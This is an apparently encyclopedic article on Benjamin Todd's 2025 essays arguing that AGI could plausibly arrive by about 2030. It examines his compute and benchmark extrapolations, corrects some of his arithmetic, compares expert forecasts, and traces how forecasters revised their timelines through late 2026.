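# Benjamin Todd's turn to short AGI timelines in 2025

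## Todd's earlier work and the essays of 2025

Benjamin Todd is the co-founder and president of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want their work to do good. Its name refers to the number of hours in an average career. The organization began as a student society at Oxford, where Todd took a master's degree in physics and philosophy, and it advises more than 1,000 people a year, according to Penguin Random House's *Benjamin Todd*, a short author biography. From December 2024, Todd wrote several essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the best known, he argued that AGI could plausibly arrive by about 2030.

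AGI has no agreed definition. In 2025 Todd used the term for AI that roughly matches human performance at most knowledge work. In the October 2026 revision of his main essay, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, he described a system "capable of doing almost all cognitive tasks better than humans". This is a higher bar, so a date forecast under one definition does not apply to the other.

A person's AGI timeline is their estimate of when AGI will arrive. Nobody can name the year with confidence, so a timeline is most useful as a set of probabilities that AGI will arrive by given dates, such as 2030 and 2050. People who follow the subject call a timeline "short" if it gives a substantial chance that AGI will arrive by about 2030.

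80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money or time. Much of that work is comparing causes, and the organisation has always advised on many of them. Todd's *Holden Karnofsky on cause selection* (October 2014), for instance, was an interview about which causes a person should build a career on. In April 2025 the organisation's topic index still ran from global health (29 items) and climate change (20) to voting reform, gun control and charter cities. It also had 51 items on technical AI safety research and 55 on long-term AI policy. AI was already one of 80,000 Hours' largest subjects before the organisation changed its strategy in 2025.

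### What he wrote before 2025

Todd says that he has written about AGI since 2014 and that its arrival within five years seemed very unlikely then. The earliest example is probably 80,000 Hours' *Want to do something about the risks of artificial intelligence?* (2014), a note from that October. It has no byline, but it asks readers to write to "ben". The success of *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom on the dangers of machines more capable than people, prompted the note. It appealed for researchers, project managers and money, and gave no date for AGI. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) reports that by December 2015 many of the people 80,000 Hours coached wanted to do research on reducing these risks.

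Dates first appear in 80,000 Hours' *Is now the time to do something about AI?* (2016), another unsigned post, which cited two outside estimates of when AI would reach human level. Luke Muehlhauser, who had reviewed the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a 70% confidence interval of 10 to 120 years. In a survey of the hundred most cited AI scientists, the median answer was a 10% chance within ten years, and the mean answer was a 10% chance within twenty. The author compared this to hearing that aliens had a 10% chance of landing within two decades. OpenAI had launched a month earlier, and the author expected it to shorten the timeline further. 80,000 Hours was therefore telling readers, nine years before the essays of 2025, that AI timelines were shortening and that they should act sooner.

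That April the organisation published a full profile of the problem. The announcement, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), cited many experts who saw a significant chance of superintelligence "sometime during this century". It put total funding for research on the risks at well under $10 million a year.

Todd did not take the advice himself. In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours he recalled a "mini call to action" from 2015 or 2016, prompted by Bostrom's book, the founding of OpenAI and the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol. He almost wishes he had followed it. At the time he judged that building up effective altruism suited his skills better, and he was still very uncertain about AI. A community of people who want to do good in general can also switch to whatever cause turns out to be most pressing, and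 recruiting others multiplies one person's effort. His posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, fit this account. In 2021 he wrote there about whether the movement was growing, how it split its resources between issues and whether small donors still mattered. He also posted two career reviews on AI that November.

His organisation, 80,000 Hours, meanwhile kept recommending AI work. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff* (2018), a talk at the effective altruism conference EA Global, the speaker remarked that only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants targeted risks from AI, yet 80,000 Hours often promoted careers in AI safety and governance. Podcast notes from 80,000 Hours (2020) say the organisation had argued that shaping AI may be one of the best ways to affect the long-term future. Its profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (August 2022) called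 reducing risks from AI one of the most pressing issues of our time.

### The essays and their dates

Todd published most of the new essays on his Substack, and several also appeared on the 80,000 Hours site or the Effective Altruism Forum, sometimes under another title. This is why the same essay may be cited with different dates.

| Date | Piece | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI? | Substack |
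| 12 February 2025 | Teaching AI to reason: this year's most important story | Substack |
| 20 March 2025 | The most important graph in AI right now: time horizon | Substack |
| 21 March 2025 | When do experts expect AGI to arrive? | 80,000 Hours; Substack on 9 April, as "Shortening AGI timelines" |
| 22 March 2025 | How to make AGI go well: a summary | Substack; a primer on the 80,000 Hours site covers the same ground |
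| March or 5 April 2025 | The case for AGI by 2030 | 80,000 Hours; Substack on 6 April |
| 29 April 2025 | Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI? | Substack |
| 24 June 2025 | How not to lose your job to AI | Substack |
| 11 July 2025 | AI is the most rapidly adopted technology in history | Substack |
| 15 August 2025 | How to Prepare for AGI | Future of Life Institute podcast |

Only the main essay's publication date is in real doubt. The revised version on the 80,000 Hours site gives March 2025 as the original date, while a bibliographic record of Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) gives 5 April, a day before the Substack copy. March is plausible because Todd describes the review of expert forecasts, dated 21 March, as a supplement to the main essay. He may have posted the essay on the site in March without publicity and promoted it in April.

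In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024), the first piece on the list, Todd supposed that AGI might come within a couple of years and asked what a private individual should do. His suggestions included getting to know well-informed people, saving heavily in case wages collapse, considering long-term fixed-rate debt, and seeking citizenship in a country likely to control the wealth from AGI. He advised doing anything time-sensitive, such as emigrating, early. He chose steps that would still be useful if AGI came late, so the essay is weak evidence of how likely he thought an early arrival was.

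Todd's next few posts were about the technology. In January he wrote notes on the economics of robots, and in February he accused the AI critic Gary Marcus of judging the field by outdated models. "Teaching AI to reason" followed four days later. In it, he wrote that most people still thought of AI as a chatbot that could draft emails but not really think. He presented the new reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step, as the story of the year.

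Todd published three pieces in three days in March. "The most important graph" introduced the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a task an AI model can complete, based on the time the task takes a human. Todd called it the metric he found most interesting. The expert review, *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (2025), compared the forecasts of company leaders, AI researchers and professional forecasters, and Todd concluded that AGI before 2030 was a realistic possibility. He drew the practical conclusion in the summary of 22 March. In the matching primer, 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, he wrote, without giving a figure, that the chance of a technological explosion driven by AGI before 2030 was "high enough to act on".

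"The case for AGI by 2030" is the longest of the essays, and the others rely on it. Todd extrapolated trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores to about 2028, and argued that this growth would run into limits around 2030, so that either AGI would arrive by roughly then or progress would slow. In the April essay on quitting, Todd presented the forecast to readers as a decision about their own jobs. Its opening line avoids the term AGI and instead describes systems that could accelerate science and automate skilled jobs within five years. Todd wrote the June essay, on which skills AI would make more valuable, for anyone worried about their own employment, whether or not they wanted to work on AI risk. The July post consisted of seven charts on how fast people were adopting AI.

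While Todd was making the case for AGI by 2030, a June newsletter from his organisation, 80,000 Hours (2025), gave reasons to expect a longer wait. It said there was "a good chance" AGI would not be here by 2030. Five months later the organisation reposted it to the Effective Altruism Forum without updating it. The newsletter does not contradict Todd's essays, since AGI by 2030 can be likely enough to plan for even if it probably won't happen. But anyone who read only the essays' titles could think he had made a firmer prediction than he had.

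The August interview, Future of Life Institute's *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025), lasted well over an hour. Todd and his host spent much of it on three feedback loops through which AI might speed up its own development: better algorithms, more and better chips, and robots that build more robots. They also discussed robot labour at around $0.20 an hour and returned to the December essay's points about savings, skills and citizenship. That same month, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had saturated FrontierMath by September 2026, and he has since written that the pace surprised even him.

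Todd's essay "How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy very fast" also continues this work, but its date is uncertain. The reading list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes it without a month or year.

### What changed, and the reason he gave

Todd's expected date for AGI certainly moved closer. He says so himself, contrasting the present with a decade ago, "when we thought timelines were much longer". We can't measure how far it moved, because neither the early posts nor his later recollections contain a probability of his own from before 2025. "Very unlikely" within five years could mean 1% or 5%. The 2016 post gave other people's figures for "human-level" AI, which may not be what Todd meant by AGI in 2025. By October 2026 he had offered rough numbers: 40% for AI with transformative effects within the next few years, 30% for a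 slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% for everything else, all assuming no major pause in development. He added that these could shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Because the later estimates are so uncertain, even a good number from 2016 would support only a crude comparison.

In 2021, Todd was writing mostly about the growth and funding of effective altruism. All twelve Substack posts he published between 21 December 2024 and 11 July 2025 were about AI or robots.

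Todd's advice changed less in 2025 than his burst of essays suggests. Since 2014, 80,000 Hours had been telling readers to consider working on AI risk. The 2025 essays added a deadline and ranked this work higher. In the March primer, Todd wrote that working on AI risk was probably the highest-impact thing that anyone able to help could do, though he did not think everyone should do it.

The main essay suggests that events of late 2024 prompted Todd to make his case when he did. It opens with the heads of the leading AI companies, who had all become more confident within a few months. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for example, had gone from "as soon as 10 years" in the autumn to "probably 3–5 years away" by January. Todd thought the executives were too optimistic, but that something real lay behind the shift. Through 2024 many observers believed that progress from training ever-larger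 language models was slowing. That year developers got a different method to work. They gave a model problems with checkable answers, had it write out its reasoning, and adjusted it towards reasoning that led to the right answer. This method produced OpenAI's o1 in the autumn and the stronger o3 three months later, in the same month as Todd's essay on personal preparation.

That explains the timing of the essays well, but it is a weaker explanation of Todd's own change of mind, which he described as more gradual in the 2026 interview. When the host asked for key moments, he described coming to appreciate how AI scaling works and that "every step in the process works". AI companies had increased their revenue about fivefold, which let them spend five times as much on chips. Because chips were also improving, that money bought about ten times the computing power. Lately, ten times the computing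 power had brought in about ten times the revenue, which companies could spend on the next round. He also said that he had been working directly on AI for "the last few years", which probably puts his career change before o1. He was recalling these events while promoting a book, and his account may be tidier than what happened. Still, it suggests that reasoning models sped up a change of view that was already under way.

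Todd also wrote about timelines to persuade people. His new guide to AI careers, written for people new to the subject, began with a chapter on timelines. He explained in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that, in his experience, nothing was more likely to make people take AI risk seriously than believing that powerful AI might come soon. He acknowledged that talking about this could also draw more people's attention to AGI.

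## The argument from computing power and benchmark trends

In "The case for AGI by 2030", Todd argued that if recent trends held until 2028, AI systems would be able to do weeks of skilled computer work on their own, an ability many people would call AGI. Some of his arithmetic is wrong, and readers can check most of it by hand.

### Four drivers of progress

Todd named four things that were making AI better in early 2025. The oldest is pretraining, in which a developer trains a neural network to predict missing text across trillions of pieces of data, adjusting its billions of parameters to make the predictions more accurate. More computing power allows more parameters and more data. By 2020 researchers had described "scaling laws", in which each tenfold increase in training compute brings a fairly steady gain in performance. These are regularities in past data, as Todd noted, and they are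 not guaranteed to hold.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning, the method behind o1 and o3, is newer. Before 2023 it didn't work, because models made so many mistakes that they rarely reached a correct answer for developers to reinforce. Once it worked, models improved quickly. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that people with a PhD in the field can mostly answer but other people mostly can't, even with Google. In 2023 GPT-4 did slightly better than guessing, and a year later o1 scored 70%, about level with the PhDs. Todd thought developers could take this method much further. The Chinese company DeepSeek had probably spent only about $1 million of compute on this stage of training its R1 model, and the largest developers could afford $1 billion. They could also produce their own training data by giving a model 100,000 maths problems and training the next model on the correct solutions.

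Some of that growth could only happen once. 80,000 Hours reports in its October 2026 revision that reinforcement learning has gone from a tiny fraction of training compute to more than half, so the compute used for it can now grow only as fast as the total.

Developers can also let a model think for longer before it answers. Todd estimated that GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute and o1 for about an hour, meaning that o1 could write as much reasoning as a person could in an hour. He expected that in 2026 someone could pay 100,000 times the normal price for longer thinking and get an answer that would otherwise have to wait until 2028. Few questions are worth $100,000 when the answer will cost $1 two years later, but some engineering and research problems are.

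The last driver is scaffolding, software that turns a reasoning model into an agent by giving it memory and tools so that it can make a plan, act on it, check the result and revise. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems that mostly take people under an hour, GPT-4 could solve almost nothing alone and about 20% with a simple scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 50%, and o3 reportedly passed 70%. METR's RE-Bench tests harder work, AI research engineering. Agents beat human experts when both had two hours, but the experts pulled ahead at around four hours. Todd called agents the most uncertain of the four drivers and thought they might need a more basic breakthrough.

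He still expected agents to improve suddenly, because a small gain in reliability per step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long task. Booking a hotel might take 20 steps. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes all 20 with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. At 99% per step, the probability is about 82%. (Todd rounded these to 10% and 80%.) An agent with 90% reliability has an even chance of getting through about seven steps, and one with 99% reliability gets through about 69. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the task. Real agents can notice a mistake and go back, but they can also repeat the same misunderstanding at every step.

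### How much growth to expect

Todd measured progress in pretraining by effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. Training compute had been growing about 4x a year. Each year, spending rose 2.5x, chips became 1.3x faster, and adapting them to AI work added another 1.3x. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of ten every two years, or about 3x a year. Multiplying 4 by 3 gives growth in effective compute of 12x a year.

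Todd projected that by around 2028 someone would train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and five years of growth at 12x a year gives about 250,000 times, which is close to his figure. In his notes, he also estimated that the 2028 model would use roughly 1,000 times GPT-4's raw compute, which is consistent with five years of growth at 4x a year (1,024 times).

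He then compared this with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he also put at 300,000x. His table describes that jump as 12x a year from 2019 to 2023, which can't be right, because four years at 12x a year gives only about 21,000x. Reaching 300,000x in four years takes growth of about 23x a year.

The jump may still have been that large. One reader pointed out that each step in the GPT series had used roughly 100 times more raw compute than the last, so two steps make 10,000x, or 10x a year over four years, much faster than the industry's trend of 4x a year. Todd replied that he counted about 500x in effective compute per generation, or 250,000x over two. So the 2028 model could be as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, but that jump would take about a year longer.

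The same reader objected more seriously that many efficiency gains work only for certain abilities or at certain sizes, and that perhaps 1.5x a year would hold across a scale-up this large. Effective compute would then grow 6x a year, for a five-year total of about 8,000 instead of 250,000. Todd answered that some allowance for better algorithms still seemed right, and that the details were getting beyond his expertise. The chart he used to illustrate the 3x figure measured image recognition, so it is weak evidence about language models. The 3x figure is the most doubtful input to the forecast of effective compute.

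Pretraining has since grown more slowly than he projected. 80,000 Hours attributes this to developers finding better uses for their compute, and says that larger pretraining runs still produce better models.

### From benchmarks to a forecast

Todd estimated what models would be able to do by listing ten benchmarks and extending recent progress on them to the end of 2026, because abilities can't be predicted from an increase in compute.

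| Benchmark | Best result in 2022 | End of 2024 | Todd's extrapolation to the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (college and professional knowledge) | 69% | about 90% | saturated |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning problems) | about 70% | about 90% | saturated |
| Humanity's Last Exam (3,000 questions at the frontier of knowledge) | under 3% | 9% | 40% to saturated |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | under 10% | 70% | saturated |
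| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 25%, equal to guessing | about 90% | saturated |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| FrontierMath (problems for professional mathematicians) | 0% | 25% | 50% to saturated |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | none of the tasks | better than experts given 2 hours | better than experts given 10–100 hours |
| METR time horizon | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 6 hours |
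| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its context) | under 30% | 60% | 90%, with a question mark |

Four of these tests (MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA Diamond and MATH) were already at or near their ceiling when he wrote, so there was almost nothing left to predict about them. The predictions for Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath, RE-Bench and the time horizon are more informative, though two of them have ranges so wide that the results would probably fall inside them. The FrontierMath range started at 50% and held up better than his forecast that August of 32%, which was far too low.

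The time horizon matters more to the argument than the other nine because it measures how much an AI system can do alone. When Todd wrote, the best models could complete tasks that take people just under an hour. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months, and since 2024 it seemed to be doubling every four. In the 45 months from March 2025 to the end of 2028, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 86 hours, or two working weeks, if it doubled every seven months, and to about 2,400 hours, more than a working year, if it doubled every four.

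Todd wrote that AI would be doing tasks of "several weeks" by then, much closer to the slower trend. The two trends give answers that differ by a factor of 28, and the choice between them depended on about a year of data. An AI system that can do two weeks of programming is a very good assistant, whereas one that can do a year's worth could run a research project.

METR usually quotes the horizon at a 50% success rate, but employers tend to want a higher one. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading models in September 2026 could do tasks of more than 16 hours at 50% reliability, but only about three hours at 80%.

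Todd expected that, if the table was right, by the end of 2026 AI would have expert knowledge of every field, write code better than people, and carry out many day-long computer tasks unaided. He thought regulation, unreliability and the cost of running the models would keep this from changing most people's work quickly. He expected the early effects in software, science and above all AI research, where researchers understand the work, have strong reasons to automate it and face few obstacles.

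Other forecasters extrapolate AI's economic impact instead of its test scores, and estimate that AI will be able to do all remote work in about a decade. Todd would reply that economic impact is a late indicator, because AI could speed up AI research before companies have worked out how to use it elsewhere.

### Why he singled out 2028 to 2032

Todd thought a breakthrough was most likely while compute and the research workforce were growing fastest, and he saw four reasons why that growth should slow after about 2028. He therefore considered it a mistake to spread the probability of AGI evenly over the coming decades, as people who don't know when it will come often do.

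- **Money.** A training run of the size he projected for 2028 would cost about $10 billion, which Google, Microsoft or Meta could pay out of annual profits of $50–100 billion. The next tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions, on the scale of the Apollo programme, and the generation after that would take trillions.
- **Power.** At the current level of chip sales, AI would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Ten times more would be 40%.
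- **Chips.** The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. It could produce about five times more of them by switching capacity from phones, but 50 times more would require an enormous building programme.
- **Researchers.** Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress requires a growing workforce. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025. If the field has to double every one to three years, it will run out of talented people.

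Todd described the result as a race in which progress would slow unless AI began to do some of the research and earn enough to pay for its own growth before these limits took hold. He thought a feedback loop might start well before AI could do every job, because tools that made a research team more than twice as productive would be like doubling the number of researchers. In 2025 he called the two outcomes roughly 50:50, though his estimate of the chance of AGI by about 2030 moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

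The argument depends on how sharp the slowdown would be, and Todd made his most important mistake in estimating this. He wrote that if compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by only 50% a year, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take more than 14 years, compared with two and a half for the original. At 12x a year, effective compute grows about 500x in two and a half years. If both inputs grow 1.5x a year, effective compute grows 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25x a year and reaches 500x in a little under eight years. Todd's figure is correct only if total effective compute grows 50% a year, so he probably counted only one of the two inputs.

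The 2026 revision projects a milder slowdown. 80,000 Hours now estimates that if compute growth falls to 50% a year, two years' worth of progress would take three to five years, or five to seven if workforce growth also slows sharply. This agrees with the multiplication above, which gives 3.3 and 6.1 years. A threefold slowdown still makes AGI less likely in any given year of the 2030s than in the years just before, but it makes AGI in 2033 or 2036 much more plausible than the 2025 essay implied.

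Frontier AI revenue has reached about $100 billion a year, so money is less of a constraint on growth in computing power than Todd expected, while chips are more of one. AI already uses about half of the most advanced chip production capacity, so its use can double only once more before TSMC has to build new factories. Those factories need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. 80,000 Hours thinks that, even at full capacity, ASML might support growth in chip production of only 20% a year from 2029.

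### The case against

Todd gave his own version of the best argument against AGI by 2030. AI could become superhuman at clearly defined tasks, so that benchmark scores keep rising, but remain poor at long, ill-defined tasks that depend on a lot of context. Reinforcement learning is difficult for these tasks because nobody can quickly check whether they have gone well, and the internet contains few records of how people do them.

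Most professional jobs involve a lot of this kind of work. Software engineers spend much of their time deciding what to build and coordinating with colleagues. If coding is half the job and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer becomes about 1.8 times as productive, and even instant coding would only double their output. Coming up with new research ideas may be the messiest task, so the feedback loop in AI research might never start. In that case, AI companies would earn too little to pay for training runs above $10 billion, competitors would give away models nearly as good, and progress would slow after about 2028.

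Todd replied that the time horizon was rising, and that longer tasks generally need more context and judgement. He added that people can often break a long task into short ones, and that human brains can do this work, so it must be possible.

The time horizon is the only one of these that bears on the date, and it doesn't fully answer the objection. METR's tasks are cleaner than most office work because METR has to be able to score them. METR did find that models were improving at a similar rate on the messier tasks in its collection, which supports Todd's case, but their performance on those tasks started from a lower level. In an episode recorded in July 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours still listed the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

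The June newsletter from 80,000 Hours (2025) illustrated the same worry with medicine. AI could already make an accurate diagnosis, but guiding a patient through six months of treatment and responding as their needs change is a different skill, and bigger models had not obviously brought AI closer to it. The newsletter also cited François Chollet, a researcher who thinks current methods are fatally flawed and that AGI will need new ideas. It noted that financial markets and governments were not acting as though a huge disruption was close. That is some evidence against short timelines, though markets can be slow to price in an unprecedented event.

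According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, in the second half of the year people came to expect AGI even later than they had before reasoning models appeared. One popular argument was that models can't learn on the job as a new employee does over months, because their parameters stay fixed after training. 80,000 Hours now includes this in its list of reasons why AGI could take longer.

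### Objections from readers

Several readers thought Todd had picked tests that favor AI. One preferred ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on which ordinary people averaged 60%, while GPT-4.5 and o3-mini scored 0.0% and no model the testers had tried reached 5%. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relied on the same benchmark and added that chatbots still made absurd errors, such as saying that an event in 2025 caused one in 2024. ARC-AGI-2 did show something models couldn't do in early 2025, but it was a poor basis for a forecast about 2030, because the best entry on the public leaderboard scored 29% later in 2025.

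Another reader brought up the 2025 USA Math Olympiad. Researchers tested leading models on its problems within hours of the contest, and none scored above 5%. Todd replied that the researchers hadn't tested o3, which was well ahead of o3-mini, and that they had graded full proofs, whereas FrontierMath checks only final answers. He had also heard that Gemini 2.5 scored about 20%. His reply was reasonable, but the objection showed a real limit of checking only final answers, since a model can reach the correct answer through invalid reasoning.

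Another reader thought the companies' own revenue projections contradicted the idea of AGI by 2030. OpenAI reportedly expected $100–120 billion in 2029 and Anthropic $34.5 billion in 2027, when Microsoft was already earning $250 billion a year. Todd answered that revenue would lag behind ability. He expected it to grow 2–4x a year, mostly from programming, until AI began to help with AI research. Companies might then keep much of their computing power for themselves. He admitted that $100 billion in 2029 was "harder to square" with his view and suggested that OpenAI thought investors wouldn't believe a higher number. The reader rightly found this too convenient. OpenAI's projection implies growth of slightly under 2x a year from about $4 billion in 2024, just below the bottom of Todd's range. The projections turned out to be a bad guide, since the industry reached an annual rate of $100 billion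 by the autumn of 2026.

One study that Todd cited to show that AI was already speeding up science has since been discredited. It reported that an AI tool made top materials scientists 80% faster at finding new materials. A reader who worked in the field replied that the tool was a specialised system for generating candidate materials, not a language model, and that the 80% applied only to the best researchers. The reader put the wider gains at about 40% more patents and 20% more prototypes, which Todd still found impressive. MIT later investigated the paper and asked for its withdrawal, saying that it "has no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". 80,000 Hours has removed the study and explains why in a footnote. The reader's lower figures came from the same paper, so they are unreliable too.

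## Expert forecasts and the record by late 2026

Todd trusted his own extrapolations more than anyone else's forecast, but he also wanted to know whether informed people thought AGI by 2030 was possible. His March 2025 review, which he has since updated as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, compares the dates by which five groups each saw a 25% chance of AGI.

| Group and date of forecast | 25% chance by | What they were forecasting | Main weaknesses |
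|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies (January 2025) | 2026 | No clear definition | Reasons to exaggerate; too optimistic in the past |
| Published AI researchers (2023) | about 2032 | AI that does every task better than humans | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers, some already wrong |
| Metaculus forecasters (January 2025) | 2027 | Four conditions, including robotic manipulation | Unusually interested in AI; skill at near-term questions may not carry over |
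| Superforecasters (2022) | 2047 | Same as Metaculus | Little knowledge of AI; answered before ChatGPT |
| Samotsvety (2023) | about 2029 | Same as Metaculus | Even more selected for thinking AI matters |

The company leaders had talked about AGI arriving in two to five years, so the 2026 date in the table is probably Todd's reading of the early end of that range. He gave their forecasts some weight despite their need to raise money, because they see the next generation of models before anyone else and had been among the most accurate about recent progress. He expected them to be wrong by perhaps a few years.

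Katja Grace surveyed thousands of researchers who had published AI papers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better than humans by 2047. Respondents gave only a 20% chance that AI could automate every occupation by 2079, although an occupation is just a set of tasks. They also gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, which is hard to reconcile with their 25% chance that it could do every task by about 2032. In 2022 they had expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Todd concluded that many researchers took near-term AGI seriously but that their exact dates weren't very reliable.

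Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. Todd thought its definition of AGI was too strict in one way and too loose in another. It requires robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system could do most remote work and still fail. It doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting near-term political and economic events. Thirty-three of them answered the Metaculus question in a 2022 forecasting tournament, and their answers to other questions depended heavily on the wording. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of the tournament, they gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, but only a 13% chance by 2070 of AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the world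 as profoundly as that would. Todd discounted their forecasts partly because they had already been wrong about how fast training compute would grow.

Samotsvety is a team of superforecasters who had studied AI more closely. In 2023 they gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, a much earlier forecast than the one they made in 2022.

Todd put some weight on every group and concluded that expert opinion could "neither rule out nor rule in AGI soon". He compared the situation to a plane that 30% of experts expect to explode, and argued that nobody should board it just because the other 70% disagree. This is a good argument for taking precautions, but it doesn't help determine whether 30% is the right number. The groups were also forecasting different things, so an average of their dates wouldn't mean much.

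### The dispute over whom to trust

Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disliked the opening of Todd's main essay, which quotes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One called these executives "outrageously motivated" to give short timelines and said that nobody relies on crypto executives to predict the future of crypto. Todd replied that it might be reasonable to ask the car industry how fast cars would be in five years. He added that he wouldn't simply defer to the executives and that his argument didn't depend on them.

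Another reader found it suspicious that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted in 2023 that something like AGI was two to three years away, and was still predicting the same some 20 months later. The reply was that the earlier prediction was of a model that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, while the later one was of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Todd agreed that the statements were compatible, though he thought Amodei had probably been too optimistic.

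The most serious complaint was that Todd treated experts inconsistently. When readers cited surveys with much later dates, he answered that publishing AI papers doesn't make someone good at forecasting and that the superforecasters' numbers were out of date. One reader asked why he had then quoted the executives at all, and accused him of playing up the experts who agreed with him and playing down the rest. Todd explained elsewhere in the thread that he had quoted the companies' claims to examine the evidence for them. He thought companies were most worth listening to about specific abilities expected in the next two or three years.

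That is a fair description of the essay, which is mostly about trends. But the reader's objection was reasonable, because Todd opened the essay with the executives even though he acknowledges in his own table that they have no forecasting expertise either.

The tournament results give little reason to prefer either superforecasters or experts over the other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate on short-run questions, and neither group beat simple algorithms.

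One reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Todd answered that his investments already left him heavily exposed to them. But investments test his view less precisely than a bet would, because AI companies can make their shareholders rich without building AGI. A bet would also have forced the two sides to agree on a definition of AGI and a date.

### Later, then sooner

Short timelines were popular in early 2025, but forecasters moved away from Todd's position in the second half of the year. In a review for 80,000 Hours recorded in January 2026, Rob Wiblin reported that the Metaculus forecast for AGI had moved from July 2031 to November 2033 in a year.

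Wiblin thought technical disappointments explained much of the change. Developers had hoped that training models on maths and code would also make them better at ordinary tasks such as booking a flight, but it mostly hadn't. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement seemed to come from letting them think for longer, which costs money every time someone asks a question. Reinforcement learning also looked very inefficient, because a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right. Toby Ord, a researcher who has analysed this, estimated that it might use compute only a millionth as efficiently as pretraining.

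The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group lengthened its timelines for another reason. Its first model had left out how research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and correcting this added one to two years.

Wiblin's explanation was out of date almost as soon as he recorded it. In December 2025 programmers discovered that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could build whole applications by itself. In his second review for 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2026, Wiblin said that the year's evidence had shortened his timeline by about a year. He now considered fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s.

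He also took back much of his argument about thinking time. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found that models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks. Having AI do a task had continued to cost around 3% as much as paying a person to do it.

The change came later and more suddenly at the AI Futures Project. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Instead of extrapolating time horizons, the three had adopted a method they preferred, estimating how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and projecting that forward. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, at the time put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50%. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers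 without AI.

By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected this to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That estimate is weak support for such a large change, because it covered a single company and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3x to 3x.

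Even Ege Erdil, who wrote what 80,000 Hours considers probably the most influential case against near-term AGI, has shortened his timelines. In early 2025 he expected economic growth to take about 35 years to exceed 5% a year. His median date for full automation is now 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Faster growth and full automation are different milestones, so Erdil's forecasts show only roughly how far he has moved.

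The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) still gives distant dates. Its median forecast in a survey of April and May 2026 was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a comparison of AGI forecasts. The forecast was for AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile across non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person.

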